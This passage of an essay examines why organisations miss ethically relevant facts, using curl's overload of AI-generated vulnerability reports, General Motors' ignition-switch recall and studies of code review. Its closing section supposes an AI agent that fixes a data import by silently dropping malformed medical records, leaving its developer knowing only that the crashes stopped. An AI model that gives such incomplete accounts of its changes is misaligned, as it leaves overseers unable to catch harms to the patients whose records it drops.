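An organisation that worries about missing something may ask its staff to report more freely, but whoever reads the reports then has to pick out what matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten out of 10,000 details matter. Cautious developers report 100 details, including five of the ten. When the company asks for anything that might conceivably matter, it receives 2,000 reports, including nine of the ten. If each report takes half an hour to assess, finding the four extra details takes another 950 hours of reading. The share of reports worth acting on drops from one in 20 to about one in 220, and a reader who finds so many harmless reports may start to skim.

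The maintainers of curl have experienced something similar with security reports. Curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations, and anyone can report a suspected vulnerability to its security team. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), described how this worked before the worst of the overload. His team of seven received three or four reports a week. Assessing each one took from hours to several days and usually involved several people, and only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities.

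AI then made reports very easy to produce, and many of the early ones described flaws that did not exist. A Russian news report, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), gives Stenberg's figures from January 2026, by which time the share of reports confirmed had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5%. The quality later improved, but the workload did not shrink. By October, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *ignore the slop*, the AI-assisted reports were much too wordy but typically accurate, so he could no longer dismiss them as nonsense.

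The team had already closed its reporting channel for all of July so that its members could rest, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. Only customers with paid support contracts could still get help with a vulnerability. In October, about ten new reports a day arrived over a weekend and the following days, roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier. In his newsletter, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that he had spent most of the week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them. The team had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities to deal with at that point.

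Most of the difficulty was working out which true reports mattered. In the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg wrote that AI was great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. In Gogoll's terms, the reports were strong on implementation knowledge but weak on contextual knowledge. Some described strange combinations of settings that no real application was likely to use. A human maintainer had to supply the missing context, and Stenberg noted that better reports take longer to assess.

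The same slides illustrate this imbalance with an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about nine cents per finding. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000 in labour, or about $36 per finding, before anyone fixed anything.

The curl team could not safely ignore its queue of reports. One report led to the discovery of a flaw that the team rated HIGH, the second most serious of its four levels. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl had published only two others of that severity since 2021. The team brought its next release forward by a few weeks to fix the flaw. Google, facing the same choice, stopped accepting some reports about its open-source software after invalid, AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according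 to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.

From 26 October, the curl team asked people to report vulnerabilities privately only if they considered them HIGH or CRITICAL, and to post the rest on a public page. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hoped that outsiders would share the work, though he did not expect the total amount of work to shrink. He also accepted that publishing flaws before they were fixed would give attackers slightly more time to exploit them. Overload had led the team first to close the channel for a month and then to accept this added risk to users.

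A company's internal channel is unlikely to receive ten ethics reports a day, because its developers are not strangers, they have other work to do, and managers can teach them what to look for. But under the new curl policy, reporters judge the severity of their own findings, which Stenberg considers fairly safe because it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. A company may not be able to assume the same of its developers. One who has never heard of the deletion promise would probably rate the 72-hour cache as trivial, or not report it at all.

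## Why asking for anything ethically relevant is circular

A company could try to learn about the 72-hour cache by asking its developers to report anything with ethical implications. The circle that Gogoll sees in this request runs as follows:

1. The instruction asks the developer to report a detail if it is ethically relevant.
2. Whether the cache is ethically relevant depends on a contextual fact, the company's promise to delete data.
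3. The developer can therefore pick out the cache only by already knowing about the promise.
4. But the company wanted reports so that somebody would connect details like the cache with facts like the promise.

The instruction is still useful when a developer who knows both facts can't change the product and needs to tell a manager who can. In that case, though, the developer has already made the connection before reporting it. By contrast, people can follow an instruction to report any fire without knowing who is in the building or what the insurance covers, because they can recognise a fire by looking at it.

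### When a fact is relevant

Probability offers one way to make "relevant" precise. A fact E is relevant to a harm H if learning E changes how likely H is, given what a person already knows. If K stands for that background knowledge, the condition is

P(H | E, K) ≠ P(H | K),

where the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose the company's lawyer, who knows about the deletion promise, thinks there is a 10% chance that some copy of the data outlives a deletion request. On hearing about the cache, the lawyer raises the probability of a broken promise from 10% to 100%. The developer has not heard of the promise but, if asked, would say there is a 2% chance that the company made one. The developer should put the probability of a broken promise at 0.2% (2% of 10%) before learning how the cache behaves, and at 2% afterwards.

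The same fact about the cache changes the lawyer's estimate by 90 percentage points and the developer's by less than two, so a developer can't tell from the code what is relevant. Strictly speaking, the cache is relevant for the developer too, because the estimate does change, but so are a great many other details that might break some law or promise. Reporting all of them would give the lawyer too many to review, and reporting only those the developer gives at least a 10% chance of mattering would leave out the cache.

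Even the 2% figure is generous, because somebody has to raise the question first, and a developer who has never thought about deletion promises has no estimate to revise.

### Meno's question

Plato described a similar puzzle in his dialogue *Meno*. Meno asks Socrates how he can look for virtue if he doesn't know what it is, and how he would know that he had found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which people cannot search for what they know, because they have no need to, or for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

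The part about recognition fits the developer best. The developer doesn't have to search for the cache, and may even have built it, but doesn't realise it's what the company is looking for.

People do find things out, so something must be wrong with the dilemma. A common diagnosis is that it treats knowledge as all or nothing. Someone who has lost their keys still knows what the keys look like. Polanyi, who discussed the same puzzle, thought that scientists can pursue a good problem because they sense that something is hidden there before they can say what it is. A developer may also know enough to suspect a problem. The company has a further advantage over Meno's lone inquirer, because its lawyer would recognise the problem as soon as somebody mentioned the cache.

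### Two facts at General Motors

General Motors (GM) took years to connect two facts about the same cars, although people in the company knew each of them. In 2014, GM hired Anton Valukas, a lawyer at Jenner & Block, to find out why it had taken so long to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. Valukas (2014) told the US Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents.

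GM's specification required a torque, or turning force, of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the key out of the Run position. According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014), an engineer at the supplier reported torque as low as 9.5 newton-centimetres in February 2002. The GM engineer in charge, who called the part "the switch from hell", approved it anyway because he did not want to compromise its electrical performance or delay production.

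GM put the switch into the Saturn Ion, which went on sale in 2002, and later into the Chevrolet Cobalt. A driver's knee could knock the key from Run to Accessory while the car was moving. The engine cut out, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbag control module also shut down, so the airbags might not deploy in a crash.

The engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 knew about the stalls but did not realise that the airbags would fail. They thought a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road. Valukas's report, quoted by GM Authority (2014), says that staff treated the switch as a "customer convenience" issue. Other employees knew about the airbags. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* quotes his finding that the Cobalt engineers failed to understand "what others at GM already knew". The U.S. Department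 of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), which includes a statement of facts that GM admitted, says that certain employees understood the connection by 2001 at the latest.

The label mattered because a carmaker has to report a safety defect to the regulator within five working days but can weigh the cost of fixing an inconvenience. GM opened an engineering inquiry in November 2004 and closed it the following March, after finding that none of the proposed fixes was "an acceptable business case". It rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. Valukas told the Senate that the engineers focused on cost because they did not understand that the problem was a safety defect.

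GM had a committee that should have caught the problem, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review. It included engineers from across the vehicle's systems so that they could recognise when a fault in one affected another (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). On 1 March 2005, the committee received a presentation with two possible "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. The day before, GM had issued a notice to dealers with "Loss of Electrical Systems" in its title. If someone had asked for a list of those systems, the answer should have included the airbags, even if the person asking had not suspected them beforehand.

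People outside GM were the first to connect the ignition switch to the airbag failures. In October 2006, two teenagers died in a Cobalt crash in Wisconsin. The following February, police reported that the ignition switch appeared to have been in the Accessory position, which prevented the airbags from deploying. In April 2007, researchers at Indiana University gave the same explanation and cited GM's own service bulletin about the switch. Around this time, a GM engineer began tracking Cobalt crashes in which the airbags had failed, and saw that the cars had often recorded the ignition as in Accessory or Off. But as late as the summer of 2011, nobody at GM had traced this to how easily the key turned.

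GM's staff finally put the facts together in 2012, after the engineer who had tracked the crashes visited a scrapyard with electrical engineers and others to look for an electrical fault. One of them noticed how easily the ignition turned in a 2006 Cobalt. The group sent someone to a bait and tackle shop for a scale for weighing fish, so they could measure the force. An electrical engineer then searched past complaints and found the old service bulletin. The next day he told his boss that the switch was a probable cause.

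The investigators were still puzzled that later Cobalts did not seem to have the problem. The engineer who approved the original switch had authorised a stronger one in April 2006 but, against GM's usual practice, kept the same part number. When an investigator asked him in early 2012 about changes that might explain the difference, he said there were none. The investigators learned of the change only in 2013, after a lawyer suing GM over a fatal crash produced X-ray photographs of an old and a new switch. Yet GM had documented the change internally, and other engineers knew about it. A note from March 2007, written during an inquiry into a different problem, mentioned the increased torque. A part number is a simple reporting tool, and anyone who relied on this one would have concluded that the two switches were the same.

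GM announced the first recall in February 2014 and had extended it to more than 2 million cars by March. By the time it settled with prosecutors in 2015, the company had acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have contributed to airbag failure. Automotive Fleet reported 124 deaths tied to the switches.

### Did the engineers need to know about the airbags?

Critics doubt that the engineers' ignorance explains as much as Valukas thought. In a letter to him, the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group, argued that GM already knew stalling was dangerous in itself. In May 2004, a senior GM committee decided to recall some Oldsmobile Bravadas and GMC Envoys because an electrical fault could make them stall. When the regulator surveyed 76 owners of those models, all of them called stalling a safety hazard. A federal judge had also ruled against GM in the 1970s over a fault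 that made cars stop running. The group accused Valukas of leaving out this evidence to protect GM from prosecution. Valukas did work for GM, and prosecutors later addressed their settlement with the company to him and two of his colleagues.

GM's admissions support some of this criticism. One manager in the 2004 inquiry, who was responsible for the Cobalt's performance, thought the switch might be a safety problem because a driver could suddenly lose power steering and power brakes. He had not thought of the airbags, but he wanted a remedy regardless of cost. His colleagues disagreed. In June 2005, two safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily turn the car off, yet GM told the press that this was not a safety concern, a position that a Cleveland newspaper called "pretty funny".

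Later that year, a senior manager kept the word "stall" out of a service bulletin to avoid attracting the regulator's attention. Some employees may also have kept quiet for reasons unrelated to what they knew. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that staff described being reluctant to raise concerns, sometimes because doing so might delay a vehicle, and that a few suggested they feared retaliation.

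In the engineers' defence, the regulator had agreed with GM that a stall was not necessarily a safety defect. But at a 2014 hearing, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Representative Diana DeGette complained that Valukas had not fully explained why GM did not treat stalling as a safety issue. Senator Claire McCaskill spoke of "deceit among engineers" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015).

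GM admitted that by the spring of 2012 some of its staff knew the ignition switch could disable the airbags. It also admitted that it did not tell the regulator for about 20 months, so ignorance doesn't explain much of that delay.

This circularity explains only part of the case. An engineer who did not know how the airbags got their power could not have reported that the switch disabled them. But nobody needed to know about airbags to see that a car could be dangerous if its engine cut out on a motorway. The manager who objected saw this, but his colleagues disagreed with him.

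The case also differs from Gogoll's examples because both missing pieces of knowledge were technical. The Cobalt engineers lacked knowledge of another part of the same car rather than of a law or a promise. This suggests that the circle can arise between two engineering teams as well as between engineers and lawyers.

### The problem of hindsight

Readers today already know about the airbags, so the connection looks easier to make than it was. After a crash, an investigator can work backwards from an airbag that failed, but an engineer in 2004 had a loose switch and many possible consequences to consider. The case also involves a selection effect, since people study this switch in such detail only because it killed people. Other loose parts may have seemed just as minor and turned out to be harmless.

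The regulator also struggled to make the connection. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that the agency blamed its failure partly on staff who did not understand airbag technology. Besides crash statistics, the agency had the right explanation on file, in a Wisconsin police report. IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case* reports that the agency, referring to that police report, admitted it had discounted or not fully investigated explanations from other sources.

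Hindsight can also make a knowledge gap look like a better explanation than it is. After almost any accident, an investigator can find two facts that nobody connected and conclude that the missed connection was the cause. One safeguard is to look at what people did before they knew the outcome. At GM, the manager's objection and the removal of the word "stall" both came years before the company understood the role of the airbags. They are good evidence that some people saw a risk, or at least saw that the regulator might see one.

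### Gogoll's model of the gap

Gogoll sets out his argument in a formal model that starts with a decision d, such as whether to launch a product that contains the 72-hour cache. I(d) is the set of implementation facts relevant to the decision, and X(d) is the set of contextual facts. R(d) is the set of ethically relevant relations, each pairing one fact from I(d) with one from X(d).

A is the set of people in the organisation. For a person a, the set Aₐ(d) contains the facts that this person can access. A relation is visible if at least one person can access both of its facts. V(d) is the set of all visible relations, and Vₐ(d) contains those visible to person a. Being able to see a relation is not the same as noticing it, so Lₐ(d) contains the relations that person a actually recognises. The share that a person misses is

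Hₐ(d) = 1 − |Lₐ(d)| / |Vₐ(d)|,

where |…| means the number of items in a set.

A person who recognises a relation r can send a message about it, mᵣ, to a colleague b. The uptake τ(a, b, mᵣ) is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how far the message is effective with that colleague. It has to reach a threshold θ before it counts. U(d) is the set of relations that somebody recognises and communicates with enough uptake to affect the decision. The ethical knowledge gap is then

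G(d) = 1 − |U(d)| / |R(d)|.

In Gogoll's invented example, a decision involves ten ethically relevant relations. Six are visible to somebody, three are recognised by somebody, and one gets enough uptake to shape the decision. The gap is the share of relations that don't get that uptake, 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

Gogoll presents this as a sketch. An organisation could not use it to measure its own gap, because counting R(d) would require knowing every relation that matters, including those nobody has noticed. The model also gives each relation the same weight, so a disabled airbag counts the same as a minor rounding error.

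The biggest problem for reporting tools is the definition of "visible". If only the developer knows about the cache and only the lawyer knows about the promise, the relation is not visible, because neither of them has both facts. Nobody can recognise it, so nobody can send a message about it, because every message in the model is about a relation that the sender has already recognised.

In real life, the developer could tell the lawyer that a cache keeps data for 72 hours, even without knowing why that matters, and the lawyer could work out the rest. The model doesn't include such messages. One could add a step in which the developer's report enlarges the set of facts available to the lawyer, and Gogoll later recommends enlarging people's sets of facts through local inquiry at points of known risk. But without that step, the model rules out by definition that pooling raw facts could help,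 so it can't show that reporting tools fail.

### Does fixing one problem help?

Gogoll also claims that removing one of his three obstacles while leaving the others in place "produces no net improvement". His own example contradicts this. Six of the ten relations are visible (60%), people recognise half of those, and a third of the recognised relations affect the decision. If a company improves one of these rates to 100% and the others stay the same, the gap gets smaller:

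| What the company fixes | Visible | Recognised | Acted on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Dispersed knowledge | 10 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| Recognition | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Uptake | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Recognition and uptake | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.40 |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The figure of 1.67 is an average over many such decisions. Fixing recognition alone doubles the number of relations the company acts on, and fixing uptake alone triples it.

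Gogoll would be right in some circumstances. If managers never act on developers' concerns, helping developers recognise more of them changes nothing, because the last rate is zero. A single repair could also fail if it made another rate worse. For example, if managers have time for only one concern per decision and developers recognise six concerns instead of three, the share that managers act on drops from a third to a sixth, and the gap stays at 0.9. The overload at curl shows that something like this can happen, but the limit on managers' time is an extra assumption that is not part of Gogoll's model.

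The table supports a more modest version of his claim. Fixing recognition alone reduces the gap by 0.1 and fixing uptake alone by 0.2, but fixing both reduces it by 0.5. A company gets more from ethics training if its managers also listen to the people it has trained. That is a good reason to combine measures, but it isn't evidence that a company that can afford only one would be wasting its money.

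### Do developers recognise ethical problems?

In the example, people miss half of the relations they could have recognised. This figure is also invented, so it isn't evidence of how often real developers miss them. Gogoll illustrates the idea with a data engineer working on an insurance company's pricing system. The system matches customers' addresses with data about the people in each neighbourhood, which brings information about race and income into the risk scores. The engineer may even know that the data is correlated with race, but treats it as a useful technical feature because it improves the predictions, and doesn't think of discrimination.

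Gogoll says that the full ethical picture in this case requires facts held by five groups, including the legal department and the marketing team, which knows that the company advertises its fairness. A model built from pairs does not easily accommodate five groups. The claim also overstates how much an engineer needs to know to raise a concern, since one who knows that a pricing system is using a stand-in for race could reasonably ask about it without having seen the company's advertisements.

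Gogoll accepts elsewhere that some concerns, such as fairness in machine learning, arise from the technology itself. He thinks engineers can learn to recognise fairness concerns through their education and through tools such as bias audits. A developer has enough information to notice concerns of this kind but may not be in the habit of looking for them, so circularity is not the main obstacle. Circularity is a much greater obstacle for concerns specific to one field, such as medicine, because a developer may not be able to tell from the code alone that it will process patients' records.

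Experience may not help developers recognize what is ethically relevant. Gogoll suggests that senior developers may be more set in their engineering habits. They could know that vulnerable people use a product and know how its cache works, yet still think of the cache only in terms of speed. He admits that this needs empirical investigation.

One experiment casts doubt on the simple remedy of telling developers to consider a code of ethics. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. This had no observed effect on their decisions compared with a control group.

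The result is relevant to Gogoll's argument but does not test it directly. Each scenario presented participants with an ethical choice, whereas a developer at work first has to notice that there is one. A general code also does not cover what a particular company has promised its users. The experiment suggests that a reminder to be ethical may have little effect, but it does not show whether developers would notice more if they had specific information about the people affected.

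A small 2019 case study by Vakkuri and colleagues is more relevant to the problem of recognition. It found that developers of AI systems for healthcare tended to think of harm as physical harm. A developer who thinks this way could sincerely answer "no" when asked whether a cache might hurt anybody. But we can't tell from a few projects how common this is, and both studies were done before AI assistants were common in everyday programming. Developers today may be able to get some of the missing context by asking one.

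### How much does a reporter need to know?

The main reply to the circularity argument is that a developer only needs to suspect, not know, that the cache breaks a promise, or to have a rough idea of what kinds of things matter. A developer who is asked specifically about deleted data, for example, already knows what to look for.

A little context can make a large difference. In the earlier example, the developer thought there was a 2% chance that the company had made a deletion promise. If a lawyer mentions at a meeting that about half of the company's products come with one, the developer should raise the probability of a broken promise to about 50%, and the cache then stands out from the thousands of other details. The lawyer did not need to know about the cache, and the developer still does not know what this product's contract says.

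This is much the same answer as the one to Meno, that a person can look for something with only a partial description of it. It also matches the INDEX problem, in which the exchange became far shorter once the manager could speak first. The GM manager who worried about power steering had a partial description too. He was wrong about, or at least missed, the consequence of the switch that would matter most, but if his colleagues had taken his advice, they would have fixed the airbag problem without knowing it existed.

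Gogoll could accept most of this. He wants companies to give developers contextual knowledge and new ways of thinking about their work, which would be pointless if nothing could break the circle. His objection applies most clearly to asking people for "anything with ethical implications" without first giving them this help.

The reply has limits. A company can list known kinds of harm but may not think of a new one. People can also fail to follow up a description they already have, as GM did with "Loss of Electrical Systems". If developers report every suspicion with a 2% chance of mattering, 49 out of every 50 reports will be false alarms, assuming their estimates are accurate. Even people close to those affected, such as hospital staff, sometimes fail to see an event as harm.

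The circularity is inescapable when a developer has no idea that a certain kind of fact could matter and nobody who knows the context asks about it. The developer then has no reason to report the fact, even when asked for more ethical concerns. In most other cases, the difficulty varies with how much the developer already knows, how much context the request contains, and how many false alarms the company is willing to investigate.

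## Code review

A code review gives each change a second reader, who might ask about something the author didn't think to mention. That could help when a function silently drops malformed records, provided the reviewer knows something relevant that the author doesn't.

Google requires a review for every change to its main codebase, and Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) describe the steps in *Modern Code Review*. The author edits some code, then looks over the differences between the old and new versions and the results of automatic checks. One or more reviewers read the changed lines in a web browser and comment on them. The author revises the code or replies, and once no issues remain, a reviewer marks the change "LGTM", for "looks good to me". The median change is 24 lines long and has one reviewer, and the median review takes under four hours. Most changes get no comments apart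 from the approval.

Suppose a nightly data import keeps crashing because some rows contain dates in the wrong format. A developer writes a function that checks each row and skips the ones that fail, and describes the change as "Skip malformed records so the import doesn't crash". The reviewer sees about 20 new lines, a loop that is easy to follow, and a test where three rows go in, one of them malformed, and two come out. The reviewer suggests a clearer variable name, the developer changes it, and the reviewer approves.

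The code is tidy and matches its description, but nothing on the screen shows that the rows are medical records or that a skipped row might contain a patient's allergy. The reviewer might have stopped to think if the function had "patient" in its name, but code shared by several products tends to use names like "record" and "row".

A careful reviewer might object anyway, because many engineers dislike code that hides errors. The obvious fix is to log each bad record. This would improve the code by engineering standards, but the import would still lose the allergy, and it would add a privacy problem because the patient's details would now also be in a file that other employees may be able to read. Gogoll uses logging as one of his examples, noting that developers see detailed logs as a sensible way to find faults and may not notice that they are also collecting sensitive data.

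Google's review tool suggests reviewers who have recently edited or reviewed the same files. They are likely to understand the code, but they may know no more than the author about the hospital that uses it.

### What reviewers usually catch

Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013) is the best-known study of what reviews achieve. At Microsoft, they observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and classified 570 review comments. Among the programmers, 44% said their top reason for reviewing code was to find defects. Yet only 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects, while 165 (29%) suggested improvements such as making the code more readable. Most of the defects were small logic errors, and only five of the 570 comments were about security.

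Reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that their main difficulty was understanding the change, and one senior developer said the hardest part was "understanding the reason of the change". Some looked for obvious errors when they did not know the code well. To find out more, reviewers ran the code, sent emails and often went to talk to the author in person. In an ordinary review, the hospital is probably most likely to come up in a conversation like this, although two developers could easily discuss date formats without mentioning it.

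Sadowski and colleagues asked Google developers about the review of one recent change. Only two of the 44 who responded said the comments had found a bug, but all 44 considered code review valuable in general. According to an early employee, Google introduced reviews mainly so that developers would write code that others could understand. Google's developers were also making about 20,000 changes each working day, so if two in 44 were typical, reviews would catch roughly 900 bugs a day. The survey is too small for a reliable estimate, but it illustrates how a check can be worth having even if it usually finds nothing.

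*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study with similar results, in which Beller and colleagues examined more than 1,400 changes that reviewers had prompted in two open-source projects. Three-quarters of these changes made the code easier to maintain, and only a quarter affected what it did. The paper explains that reviewers can often comment on naming or readability from the changed lines alone, but to find a functional fault they must work out how the change affects the rest of the program. A reviewer needs information from outside the program to recognise the lost allergy as a problem.

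*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites earlier work in which 64.7% of pull requests (changes submitted for review) received no comments. A lack of comments doesn't prove that a review was careless, since some changes need no correction. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) reports a survey of people who write research software, in which 62.3% strongly agreed that review makes code more maintainable, but only 41% strongly agreed that it reduces bugs.

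Developers value comments on how code behaves. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) reports a survey by Turzo and Bosu in which practitioners ranked comments on functional defects and validation among the five most useful kinds. Missing or insufficient checks are also among the main functional problems in the review tasks collected for *From Static to Dynamic* (2026). But the import function does check its input, and the harm comes from what it does with the records that fail, so a reviewer looking for a missing check would find nothing wrong with it.

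These counts cannot show how often reviewers miss ethical problems, because they cover only the comments people made.

### Telling reviewers to look for security flaws

Security offers better evidence, because researchers can plant a flaw in code and see who finds it. Reviewers seldom raise security unprompted. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, concerned possible security flaws. The share in the Microsoft sample was similar.

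Braz and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a program for managing employees' holidays, without telling them that the study was about security. The code contained one of two flaws, both caused by failing to check what a user typed in. In one version, the program inserted the user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker could add their own commands. Textbooks cover this flaw, which is called SQL injection. The other version had a flaw with no well-known pattern. It accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, and a user could exploit this.

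Of the 80 people who received the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the 66 who received the unchecked number (21%) found it. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 of the remaining 28 people found the SQL injection, but only 7 of the remaining 52 found the unchecked number. The warning helped far more when people already had a pattern to look for. One person who succeeded the second time explained, "At first I was looking mainly for good programming practices".

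*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) compared giving reviewers a simple instruction with giving them a checklist as well. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code that registered website users. The code had two flaws. It logged the user's email address and unencrypted password when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

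The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The first group received no special instructions. The second was asked to look for security issues and given a definition of a vulnerability. The other two received the same request plus a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items tailored to this code. Both checklists included items that pointed to the two flaws.

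| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that people told to focus on security were "eight times more likely" to find a vulnerability. That figure compares odds (successes divided by failures), not success rates. Across both flaws, the uninstructed group found 8 out of 66 (12%), and the three instructed groups found 127 out of 234 (54%). The instructed groups' success rate was about four and a half times as high, which is still a very large effect for a short instruction.

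The checklists made no statistically significant difference beyond that, though the groups were small enough that a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Some participants said a checklist had made them look again. Others lacked the knowledge to use one, including a participant who had considered MD5 a good choice.

### Why the instruction worked

The instruction "Look for security issues" helped reviewers even though it named no particular flaw, just as "report anything with ethical implications" names no particular harm. General instructions are therefore not always circular. This one apparently helped because many of the reviewers already knew that passwords don't belong in logs but were thinking about something else. One uninstructed participant admitted to concentrating on structure and readability, and another assumed that "there would be some separate security assessment".

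The experiment weakens the claim that people can't select ethically relevant details unless they already have the full context. A leaked password is itself a privacy problem, so the result is fairly direct evidence that an instruction can help reviewers find one kind of ethically relevant fact. One reviewer who found the leak mentioned the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. A company could reasonably expect to find more personal data in its logs if it asked reviewers to look for it.

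The lost allergy is harder to find than the two flaws planted in *Less is More*, which a competent reviewer could recognise from the code without knowing anything about the customer. Telling the reviewer of the import function to think about ethics would not reveal that the records are medical. The low success rate for the unchecked number also suggests that a warning does little when people have no familiar pattern to look for, even if they can see all the evidence.

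A more specific question might work better, such as "What happens to a person whose record this function drops?" The author and reviewer may not know the answer, but they could notice that and ask a product manager. The experiments did not test such questions.

The only person in the uninstructed group who found the password leak worked at a bank that emailed its staff warnings about sensitive information, such as card numbers, appearing in logs. The emails had given the developer what Gogoll calls contextual knowledge, and it helped with code the developer had never seen before. One case isn't enough to tell how well such emails work, but they take little effort to try.

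The results may not carry over fully to everyday work. The participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code, and each received the instruction just before a single review. Reviewers may soon stop reading an instruction that appears above every review. Both experiments also took place before AI assistants were common, and a reviewer today could ask one to check for passwords in logs or for MD5. The success rates are therefore an outdated guide to what a well-equipped team will find, but they are still useful evidence of how much depends on what reviewers are asked to look for.

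### Searching for discussions of ethics

In *Automatic Detecting Unethical Behavior in Open-source Software Projects*, Win, Wang and Tan (2023) searched GitHub, a website where developers share and discuss code, for "ethic" and related words such as "unfair" and "unprofessional". They read the 1,235 issues and pull requests they found and kept 316 that described behaviour someone considered unethical.

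The people involved did discuss harm to users. Thirty-six of the cases concerned privacy, and another 36 concerned software that gave users no proper choice about a feature. But 140 were about credit for copied work or problems with licences, which are familiar disputes among open-source developers.

A search like this finds only concerns that somebody has already described in ethical language. It would find a complaint that collecting certain data is "unethical", but not the approval of a change called "Skip malformed records". It would also miss a reviewer who prevents a privacy problem by writing "this puts the user's email in the log, please remove it", because the comment contains none of the search terms. The 316 cases therefore show what kinds of ethical complaint people make in public, but not how often reviews overlook a problem or solve one without describing it in ethical language.

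A better test would be to show a random sample of approved changes to people who know how the products are used. They could count the problems that the original reviewers missed and compare them with the ones the reviewers caught. This would take a lot of work, because those people would need help to understand the code.

### When an AI agent writes the change

So far, the author of the import function has been a person who knows that it drops records, even if they don't realise why this matters. When an AI agent writes the function, there may be no such person. A developer asks the agent to stop the import from crashing. The agent edits the code, runs the tests and submits the change, and the developer may learn only that the crashes have stopped. The reviewer could then be the first human to learn that the function drops records.

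This goes beyond the ethical knowledge gap that Gogoll describes, because the fact about the dropped records can be found in the code, but perhaps nobody knows it. The developer has nothing to report until somebody reads the code or asks an AI system to explain it.

Reviewers seem to be aware of the difficulty. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, with matching questions about changes written by people and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI's changes less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If uncertainty remained at the end of a review, 19.4% would block a human's change and 43.9% would block an AI's. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review of a human's change for 14.6% of respondents, and of an AI's change for 29.3%.

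The same team examines who bears the burden of this extra checking in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). They use "reviewability debt" to mean the work a reviewer has to take on when generated code arrives without a clear reason, adequate testing or a person responsible for it. The paper appears to draw on the same 239 respondents, so it should not count as independent confirmation of the first paper's findings.

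What people say in a survey may differ from what they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect, but developers were more likely to accept incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Records of real projects are mixed. Rahman and colleagues' *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. It also cites a study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review at all.

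The amount of code is also a problem, because agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. In *Less is More*, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to notice the password in the log. Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023) note in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* that many companies already expect a response within about 24 hours. Among the 75 people they surveyed, the median answer for the largest acceptable change was 800 lines, five times as much as in the *Less is More* experiment. A reviewer who hurries through 800 lines will probably miss the one that skips a record.

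Some projects are trying to keep a knowledgeable human involved. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, of which 118 had policies on AI. Most of these policies allowed AI-assisted contributions, and 74% required human involvement. Reviewers will have somebody to ask if this means a person must be able to explain what the code does with a malformed record, but not if the person only has to click "submit".

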